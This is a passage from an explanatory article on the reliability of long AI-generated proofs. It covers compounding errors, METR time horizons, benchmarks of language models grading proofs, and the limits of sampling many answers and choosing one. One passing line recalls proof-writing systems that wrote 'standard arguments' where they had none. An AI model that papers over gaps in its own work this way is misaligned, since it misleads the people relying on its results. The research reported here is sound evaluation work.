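Despite these objections, the simple formula fits some data well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a geometric curve, which has the form qⁿ, fitted better than a straight line or a threshold. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The study compared the geometric curve only with these two fairly crude alternatives, and not with curves in which the error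 rate changes gradually.

### Mistakes that a model can repair

A wrong step spoils an answer only if it goes uncorrected. If a model makes an error once in 1,000 steps on average but catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its per-step reliability rises from 99.9% to 99.99%. Its chance of getting a 1,000-step answer right then rises from 37% to 90%.

Models that reason at length can abandon a bad idea before they write the final proof. Coding agents can also run a program and read the error message if it crashes, though a false lemma produces no such message. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared transcripts of failed runs by an old GPT-4 model and a later one, and found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

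A model's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. During pretraining it continues text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it continues its own text, which may contain oddities absent from its training data. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this in earlier text generators and reported that errors accumulate and that perplexity fails to capture the accumulation.

### Long multiplication and running totals

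*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) is the best-known experimental support for the pessimistic view. It tested models on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, all of which break down into many small steps. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell close to zero with longer numbers.

Models that Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned on many examples did very well on problems of the sizes they had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Correct answers were also more common when the training data contained the same pieces of the calculation. The researchers took this as a sign that the models were matching familiar pieces instead of learning the general method. They tested models from early 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length.

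Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that didn't require them to devise a method. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning.

All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If its error rate had been constant, its accuracy would have been at most 95.5% per turn, well below its actual first-turn accuracy. Its error rate must therefore have risen as the task went on.

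Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled history with more errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but they also did worse when it contained errors.

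Qwen3 models with reasoning enabled did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce a correct total instead of a likely continuation. But these models also ran without their reasoning from earlier turns in context, and deleting the earlier history helped ordinary models too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that likelihood training causes self-conditioning.

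Self-conditioning can't explain why flawless runs became rare, because a model has no mistakes of its own to condition on until it makes the first one. The decline must come from errors that follow a clean history, a problem that larger models mostly overcame. Self-conditioning does make repair harder, because a model that has made one mistake is more likely to make another.

In another test, models received many words at once and could reason before answering. The test measured the largest number of additions each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table gives the reliability per step that would produce this result under the simple model.

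| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage more than six steps. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100. Reasoning makes the output much longer, so a constant error rate per token would have made success less likely. The improvement is strong evidence against a fixed *e*, at least for addition. The implied reliabilities include any slips that the models corrected along the way, and the steps in a long proof are much less uniform than those in addition.

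### Sudden gains in exact-match scores

Under the simple model, steady progress can also look abrupt. Suppose an answer has 100 steps and each new generation of language models halves the error rate per step.

| Error rate per step | Average share of steps right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 96% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 98% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% |
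| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% |

Scores would improve slowly from 92% on a test that gave credit for each step, but on a test that required the whole answer to be correct, they would stay near zero for two generations and then improve rapidly.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many "emergent abilities", skills that seem absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, the sudden gains became gradual. Using larger test sets, they also found that small models were occasionally right, though their exact-match scores had looked like zero.

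A jump in the share of correct proofs is a sudden benefit to someone who needs a complete proof, but it doesn't by itself mean that the model has suddenly acquired a new ability. The underlying improvement can also be large. For long proofs of any given length, going from 5% to 95% correct takes about a 58-fold cut in the error rate per step, or almost six halvings, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 is about 58.

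This account poorly explains the jump in USAMO scores between 2025 and 2026, because most of the failed proofs in 2025 were far from correct. It could explain more of the gains on First Proof, where one bad lemma can invalidate a proof several pages long.

### The gap between 50% and 80% horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's *50% horizon* is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed 80% of the time.

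Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work. With a 50% horizon of *h*, it then succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−t/h), which is the formula for radioactive decay. The two horizons should have a fixed ratio:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

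Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing a post by Ethan Mollick, puts its 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore at least 5.2 times as long as the 80% horizon. If the failure rate were constant, an 80% horizon of that length would imply a 50% horizon of only 9.6 hours.

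Taken at face value, the gap rules out a single constant failure rate across all tasks. However, the two horizons are not separate measurements. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results and reads both horizons from it. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve, which is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The ratio of the two horizons is then 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope β. A ratio of 3.1 corresponds to a slope of 1.22, and a ratio of 5.2 to a slope of 0.84.

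For Mythos, that slope is very uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR does not consider such measurements robust enough for precise comparisons. Only 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for five of them and estimates for the rest.

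Occasional failures on very short tasks can also distort the slope by flattening the whole curve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, so the ratio between them more than halved.

For the models that were recent in March, using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Mythos, the ratio of its 50% horizon to its 80% horizon would fall from 5.2 to 1.7, so a ratio of 3.1 is still possible.

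Even a reliable ratio of 5.2 would be compatible with a constant failure rate *within* each task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy for the model, with a half-life of 120 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. Overall success falls to 80% at 2.8 hours and to 50% at 14.5 hours, a ratio of 5.2.

Real tasks of similar length differ in how hard they are for a model. On tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated how much harder or easier a task can be than its length suggests. One standard deviation was equivalent to making the task 4.7 times longer or shorter, though errors in the estimated human times probably account for some of this variation.

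Differences between tasks may also explain why failure seems to become less likely as a model gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted curves that allow the failure rate to rise or fall over time, and found that it fell for every model and faster for humans. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the assumption of a constant rate in February 2026. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when METR's curve has a ratio of 4 or more, a mixture of tasks with different constant rates can produce exactly the same curve.

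Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If every task has a constant failure rate, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. If the failure rate falls during a task, the two short runs are less likely to both succeed, because they go through the risky start twice.

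Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the older data, the results pointed to a rising rate for five leading models. In the newer data, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times.

Reading these results as changes within a task assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. This assumption can't be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two different lengths. Zhao suggests running models repeatedly on shorter and longer portions of the same task.

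## How well language models check proofs

Checking a long proof for mistakes takes experts a lot of time, as it did for First Proof, so many researchers would like a model to do the grading instead.

A model grader receives a problem, a proof and instructions about the marking scale. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a known correct proof, and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn marks. It returns a mark, usually out of 7 for olympiad problems, and often a written justification.

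*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes a marking scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO, which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. Five of the seven marks are for showing that a related polynomial has two consecutive zero coefficients. The other two are for a lemma that the roots of such a polynomial cannot all be real and distinct. A solution with a flawed lemma can therefore earn up to five marks without proving the theorem.

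How accurate a grader must be depends on how its marks are used. A researcher comparing two models needs their average marks, which can be right even if the grader is too generous to some proofs and too harsh on others. A mathematician who wants to build on a particular proof needs the grader to detect any fatal gap in it. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a grader accepts, measures how often it misses such gaps. Early graders did badly even on averages, as o3-mini did when it marked its own 2025 USAMO solutions.

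### QEDBench

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared how language models and human experts grade proofs in university mathematics. They took 272 problems from ten fields, mostly from textbooks and qualifying exams, and reworded them so that models could not simply recall a solution. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, each in their own field. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

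The possible marks were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass. A proof marked 0.9 may leave a fact unexplained or omit a small edge case, while a proof marked 0.75 contains an actual but local error. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

Many of the near misses are in the 0.75 band. Gonzalez and colleagues describe proofs there, especially in analysis, as structurally sound but with subtle, fatal gaps, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. For *x* from 0 to 1, the functions *x*, *x*², *x*³ and so on approach 0 at every point except *x* = 1, where they always equal 1. This is pointwise convergence, and the limit has a jump that none of the functions has. Uniform convergence is a stronger condition that rules out such a jump. If a proof assumes uniform convergence after establishing only pointwise convergence, a short extra argument may repair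 it, or the convergence may not be uniform, in which case the whole approach fails.

Seven models then graded the same proofs, using a marking scheme for each problem. The table shows the three models with published error rates. The two approximate figures were calculated from the pass rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
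| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | About 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | About 2.5% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', largely because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections offset each other. Out of every 100 proofs, it accepted about 13 wrong ones and rejected about 8 correct ones, so its pass rate was 4.5 points above the experts'. About one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed was wrong.

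Some of these false acceptances are close calls. For example, a grader that gives 0.9 to a proof the experts marked at 0.75 counts as accepting a wrong proof. But the graders were just as lenient when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a plain pass or fail, so the fine-grained scale does not explain the leniency. A stricter marking scheme that penalised advanced theorems used without proof hardly changed GPT-5.2 Pro's agreement with the experts.

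The test may have been unfair to models that don't reason before they answer, such as Llama 4 Maverick. Each grader had to give its mark before explaining it, so Llama 4 Maverick had no chance to work through a proof first. But GPT-5.2 Pro, which does reason first and had written the first drafts of the marking schemes, still accepted 38% of the wrong proofs.

In some fields the models graded too harshly. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's marks averaged 0.14 below the experts' and Grok 4's 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted unstated steps in standard contour integrals, while the models required every step to be written out. Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were also slightly too harsh on algorithms, probably because they marked down correct but unfamiliar pseudocode.

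In combinatorics, by contrast, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were 0.36 too high and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. Proofs in that field were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, passed 27.3% of the combinatorics problems but all of those on ordinary differential equations. Because a perfect proof cannot be marked too high, part of the difference in leniency comes from the difference in how often the proofs were correct.

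*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, a 2026 paper, reports that models more often rejected correct proofs than accepted faulty ones. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs. DeepSeek-Reasoner accepted 28 of the 53 faulty proofs, and Gemini 3.1 accepted none. A grader that rejects every proof has a false acceptance rate of zero, so that rate means little without the share of correct proofs rejected.

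### Inserting errors into correct proofs

Researchers who collect model-written proofs cannot control which errors the proofs contain. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead added subtle errors to correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO. For each new version of a solution, they picked a target mark at random and inserted errors that would lower its mark to the target. The solutions and marking schemes came from *MathArena* (2025), a project whose researchers use expert graders because they consider automatic grading of proofs insufficient.

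If later steps in a proof depend on a step with an error, they lose marks too. In Problem 6, for instance, a wrong definition of the runs of cupcakes undermines most of what follows. In total, the researchers inserted 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 calculation errors and 6 incomplete justifications. Two experts independently marked each of the 48 finished solutions.

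The study measures agreement mainly by *quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK:

QWK = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Each disagreement counts as the square of the difference between the two marks, so a gap of 3 marks counts nine times as much as a gap of 1. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. The two experts reached 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions and were within one mark on 85%.

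Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 graders, counting versions of a model with and without reasoning separately. None reached 0.70, a level sometimes treated as acceptable for automatic scoring in education, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without those materials, the best reached 0.53. The table gives results averaged over single attempts for some of the graders, with bias in marks out of 7. A positive bias means the grader's marks were too high on average.

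| Grader | QWK with reference and scheme | QWK without | Bias with | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.46 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, better version | 0.51 | 0.50 | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 0.29 | 0.05 | +2.1 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | 0.23 | 0.07 | +2.1 | −2.5 |

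Without the reference solution and marking scheme, most of these graders switched from marking too generously to marking too harshly. This may be because the solutions are correct proofs that were damaged in a few places. A grader that detects the damage but has no marking scheme for valuing the undamaged steps may give the whole proof almost nothing. Giving 0 to a proof worth 4 under the marking scheme is a serious marking error, but it still correctly rejects a proof that doesn't work. These biases therefore can't be read as false acceptance rates.

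The extra material did not help every model. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B matched the experts' judgments slightly more closely without it. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often failed to follow the reference solution and invented content instead.

A more elaborate grading procedure helped some models a lot. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes an argument that the proof deserves that mark. It then repeatedly rates how fair the arguments are, making more attempts at the promising marks. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from about 0.3 to 0.57, still below the experts' 0.76. The procedure also needs a reference solution, which doesn't exist for a new theorem.

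The test was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and none of the 20 graders is a current flagship model. The correct solutions had been public for months, so some graders may have seen them in training. If so, the results without a reference solution overstate how well those graders check proofs.

### More favourable results

Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench has produced the highest published correlations between model and expert marks. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs by 14 models on 30 basic and 30 advanced olympiad problems, using the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average mark for each model had a correlation with the experts' average of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87.

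The same paper includes a much harder test of grading, with 1,000 proofs and no reference solution or guidelines. Graders placed each proof in one of four categories: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The categories were about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best grader, o3, was right 54.0% of the time. Luong and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier test to the missing reference material and to the earlier test's averaging over 30 problems, which smooths out errors on single proofs. They recommend using their grader alongside human checking, partly because it sometimes misses high-level logical errors and marks down correct but unconventional proofs.

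Ma and colleagues looked at individual proofs in their dataset, ProofBench, which contains 435 proofs by three models for 145 competition problems. Experts marked each proof out of 7. Their best grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and combines the marks. When it combined them by taking the median, its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average.

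With both a marking scheme and a reference solution, a single run of o3 was off by 0.96 marks on average, compared with 1.07 with only the marking scheme, 1.33 with only the reference solution and 1.68 with neither. With neither, o3 was too generous by 0.9 marks on average, whereas most graders in the error-insertion study were too harsh. o3 was generous mainly to bad proofs, giving those worth 0 to 2 marks an average of 1.7 too many, and it tended to undervalue good ones. The mix of proofs may explain part of the difference between the studies, since ProofBench has many bad proofs, while the error-insertion study used solutions that were originally correct and are probably better on average.

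ProofGrader's accuracy also depended on using the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues substituted newly generated schemes, even from the same model and prompt, its agreement with the experts fell. Some of the original agreement therefore came from using the same marks for each step, which has little to do with the ability to find errors.

The third favourable result has a caveat about partial credit. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) first asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark proofs in a single step without reference solutions. On solutions from MathArena, its marks correlated at 0.67 with the human marks, but the QWK was only 0.36. Its marks were off by 2.3 on average, whereas giving every proof the average mark would have produced an error of about 1.9.

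Most of the problem was excess credit for weak and partly correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues found that the model separated correct from incorrect proofs well, and they say it can reliably flag even subtly incorrect ones. But for that separation they counted proofs with 5 or more marks out of 7 as correct, and their scale defines a 5 as "one small flaw", so a proof with a single small error would count as correct. They saw little overmarking among the better proofs, but few proofs in either of their datasets had marks between 2 and 6, so the evidence on near misses is limited.

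Their remedy, Ref-Grader, starts from a collection of human solutions. The model groups them by approach, finds the group most similar to the proof, breaks a solution from it into its main ideas, and divides the seven marks among them. It then looks for errors in the proof and for contradictions with the reference solution. The resulting marks agreed substantially better with human marks than those from single-step grading did.

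### How a high correlation can hide near misses

In an invented example, four models each attempt 30 problems. Experts give 7 to a correct proof, 6 to a near miss and 0 to a far miss. A grader gives the same scores, except that it gives every near miss a 7.

| Model | Correct | Near misses | Far misses | Experts' average | Grader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
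| B | 6 | 3 | 21 | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 14 | 3.60 | 3.73 |
| D | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The correlation between the two sets of averages is above 0.999, although the grader accepted all 13 near misses. Without averaging, the correlation across the 120 individual proofs is still 0.996, the average error is 0.11 marks, and every mark is within one mark of the experts'. All these measures mainly reflect the large difference between hopeless proofs and good ones, whereas a near miss differs from a correct proof by only one mark.

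The overall false acceptance rate is also misleading. The grader accepted only 13 of 80 wrong proofs, or 16%, because most were easy to reject. As models improve, far misses become rarer, so near misses make up a larger share of the wrong proofs. They are 1 in 28 of model A's wrong proofs but half of model D's, so the same grader accepts 4% of A's wrong proofs and 50% of D's.

Correlation also ignores constant offsets. If a grader added 2 marks to every proof worth 5 or less, its scores would correlate perfectly with the experts' scores on those proofs, but it would give full marks to every proof worth 5.

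Matching averages from a model grader and experts can be equally misleading. On graduate graph theory problems in *GTBench* (2026), the model grader gave GPT-5 82% and the experts gave it 81%. They closely agreed on no other model, and the benchmark's evidence suggests that the grader struggles with subtle definitional errors in long proofs.

Correlation is a sensible measure for ranking 14 models by how well they write proofs. But someone deciding whether to trust one proof needs the false acceptance rate for near misses alone, which neither IMO-Bench nor ProofBench reports. QEDBench's rate of 38.0% combines near misses with worse proofs. The rate for near misses is probably higher, because worse proofs should be easier to reject.

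### Why near misses are hard to catch

Style explains some of the false acceptances. Ma and colleagues examined ProofGrader's larger errors and found that it rewarded solutions for following the marking scheme's structure or using sophisticated techniques, even when their central claims were false. It also often classified fatal logical errors as minor gaps in justification. In QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but the correlations were below 0.17, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks showed no such correlation, so typesetting doesn't explain its false acceptances.

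Weaker graders can accept answers with almost no content. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites tests in which the answer was only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

Omitted steps are harder to judge, because good proofs omit steps too. One QEDBench problem concerns a network of *n* points and assumes that every set of exactly *n*/2 points has many neighbours. The natural proof needs the same fact for sets of *n*/2 or more points. The missing step is easy, because a larger set contains a set of *n*/2 points, whose neighbours are also neighbours of the larger set. Under the marking scheme, a proof that skips this step passes if the rest of it shows the writer knew the step was needed, but fails if the writer seems to think the assumption covers larger sets directly.

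The two proofs can contain the same line at that point, so the grader has to judge from the surrounding text whether the writer could have filled the gap. That is reasonable with a human writer. But a language model can write fluent surrounding text whether or not it could have filled the gap, just as the First Proof systems wrote "standard arguments" where they had none.

An omitted condition is also hard to spot because every line of the proof may look fine. In a QEDBench algorithms problem about arbitrary graphs, solvers assumed that the graph was finite, which let their induction finish. In another problem, they left out the requirement that the graph be connected. To notice such an omission, a grader has to compare the proof with the exact problem statement and look for what the proof never uses or checks. Invented citations are hard to spot too, because a grader that receives only the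 problem and the proof can't look up whether a cited proposition exists.

A grader may also miss the gaps that a similar model missed when it wrote the proof. Mahdavi and colleagues argue that a model has trouble judging progress on an approach it could not complete itself, even if it can solve the problem another way.

The evidence suggests that models favour proofs by their own family only slightly. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 marks out of 7 too many, and o3's proofs slightly too few. However, all three graders were most generous, or nearly so, to Gemini's proofs. After adjusting for each grader's overall generosity and for how generously all three treated each writer, the extra credit for a model's own work is only 0.2 to 0.4 marks. QEDBench found an effect of about the same size, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

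Blind spots common to models from different companies seem more serious. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the errors of nine leading graders overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes. If every pair of graders has the same correlation ρ between their errors, the usual formula for the number of independent votes is

9 / (1 + 8ρ)

which equals 2 when ρ is about 0.44. Suppose each grader accepts 38% of wrong proofs, and a proof passes only if every grader accepts it. Nine independent graders would all accept about one wrong proof in 6,000, but two would accept 14%. Real panels won't follow this calculation exactly, because some wrong proofs fool nearly every model while others fool none. Experts have blind spots too: in the Open Proof Corpus, as Ospanov and colleagues report, their simple right-or-wrong verdicts agreed about 90% of the time.

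## Sampling many answers and choosing one

A model that usually gets a problem wrong can still solve it if it has enough attempts and someone can tell which attempt is right. It is often easy to produce one correct answer among many but harder to identify it, especially when the answers are proofs.

### The chance of at least one correct answer

If each sampled answer is correct with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Samples are independent draws, so *k* of them are all wrong with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance that at least one is correct is

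pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.05, a single sample is correct 5% of the time, but at least one of 64 samples is correct 96% of the time.

In practice nobody knows *p*. Researchers draw *N* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of *k* samples would include at least one of those:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *N*. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting *p* = 1/4 into the first formula gives 44%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@2 on average.

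Both formulas apply to one problem at a time. A model that is right 5% of the time on every problem would solve about 96% of them in 64 samples. A model that is right 10% of the time on half of the problems and never on the rest also averages 5%, but it would solve only about half of them in 64 samples.

Real models are closer to the second case. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of programming contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If each sample had the same 0.02% chance of solving any problem, 10,000 samples would have solved 86% of them.

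The gains were still large. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

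However, the same tests both picked out the successful patches and scored them. A maintainer with a new bug usually has no test for it yet, and would need another way to find the right patch among 250.

Brown and colleagues had no automatic checker to choose among sampled answers on MATH, a set of problems with short final answers. The share of problems for which Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the right answer at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. To choose one answer, they tried two common methods, majority voting and a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers. With the better method, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

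Voting stops improving because it converges on the model's most common answer. If 20% of samples give the right answer and 35% agree on a wrong one, adding samples makes voting more likely to choose the wrong answer. Voting is also of little use for proofs, since two proofs of the same theorem almost never match word for word.

The 98.4% also includes lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000 on the same problems. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so much of that gain was probably luck. A valid proof is unlikely to turn up this way.

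### What an acceptance is worth

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-*n* to succeed, where best-of-*n* means sampling *n* answers and returning the one that a verifier or ranking puts first. But their version chooses using the task's true reward, which never scores a wrong answer as right, whereas real verifiers sometimes do.

Let *a* be the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate. Out of all samples, a share *pa* are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

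pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

When *p* = 0.05, about three of 64 sampled proofs are correct and 61 are wrong. A grader with *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.38, the rate at which GPT-5.2 Pro accepted wrong proofs in QEDBench, would accept about three correct proofs and 23 wrong ones, so only about 12% of the accepted proofs would be correct.

The next table gives the result for other values, still with *a* = 0.95.

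| Share of samples correct | f = 38% | f = 10% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 9% |

A grader that works well for a strong model can be nearly useless on problems the model hardly ever solves, which are the problems where people most want to draw many samples.

The formula doesn't include the number of samples, so drawing 6,400 samples instead of 64 produces a hundred times as many accepted proofs, but still only 12% of them are correct. Anyone who returns the first answer that passes will therefore be right at most 12% of the time. A model that is right 13% of the time on its first attempt would do better than unlimited sampling from the weaker model.

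Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings in code. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model and used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on the much larger EvalPlus test suite to see which were correct. Several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of samples.

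Accepted programs from weaker models were more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that these models write fragile solutions because they understand the tasks less well. The formula predicts much of this pattern, because a lower *p* reduces the share of accepted programs that are correct even if every model's wrong programs pass the tests equally often. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the ceiling.

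Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many samples to draw when a wrong program does harm. They assigned a reward of 1 to a correct program, a penalty to a wrong program that passed the tests, and zero if nothing passed. Even if computing were free, the best limit on attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was larger than the reward, it was sometimes best not to use the model at all.

For a single problem, the formula would never give a limit like that. More samples make an acceptance more likely without changing what it is worth on average, so one should draw either no samples or as many as possible. A limit makes sense only because problems differ. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the rest, while the tests accept every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the average reward per problem is

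| Most attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.001 |

By the fourth attempt, nearly all the easy problems have an accepted program. The remaining problems are mostly hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is about ten times as likely to be wrong as right.

### Why repeated approvals are worth less than they seem

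One remedy is to check each proof more than once and accept it only if it passes every check. If three checks are independent, correct proofs pass all of them with probability *a*³ and wrong proofs with probability *f*³. In the example with *p* = 0.05, the correct share of accepted proofs rises from 12% to 45%. With seven independent checks, it would reach 97%. About 30% of correct proofs would fail at least one of the seven, but more sampling could replace them.

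But the checks are not independent, because the same model tends to miss the same errors each time it reads a proof. Suppose that 30% of wrong proofs pass every check, and that the grader accepts each of the others about 11% of the time. Its overall false acceptance rate is still 38%, but requiring three approvals instead of one now raises the share of accepted proofs that are correct only from 12% to 13%. With five, the share falls back to 12%, because nearly all the remaining wrong proofs are ones that always pass, while each extra check rejects a few more correct proofs.

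Repeated grading has the same limitation as repeated sampling on the hard problems in pass@k, because an average rate hides the cases where repetition doesn't help. Using different models as graders helps only if they miss different errors, and the mistakes of leading graders overlap heavily.

### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured grading and selection of proofs. The corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 problems, most of them from high-school competitions. Thirteen judges, all former IMO contestants or finalists in their countries' IMO selection, marked each proof correct or incorrect, and passed 43% of them.

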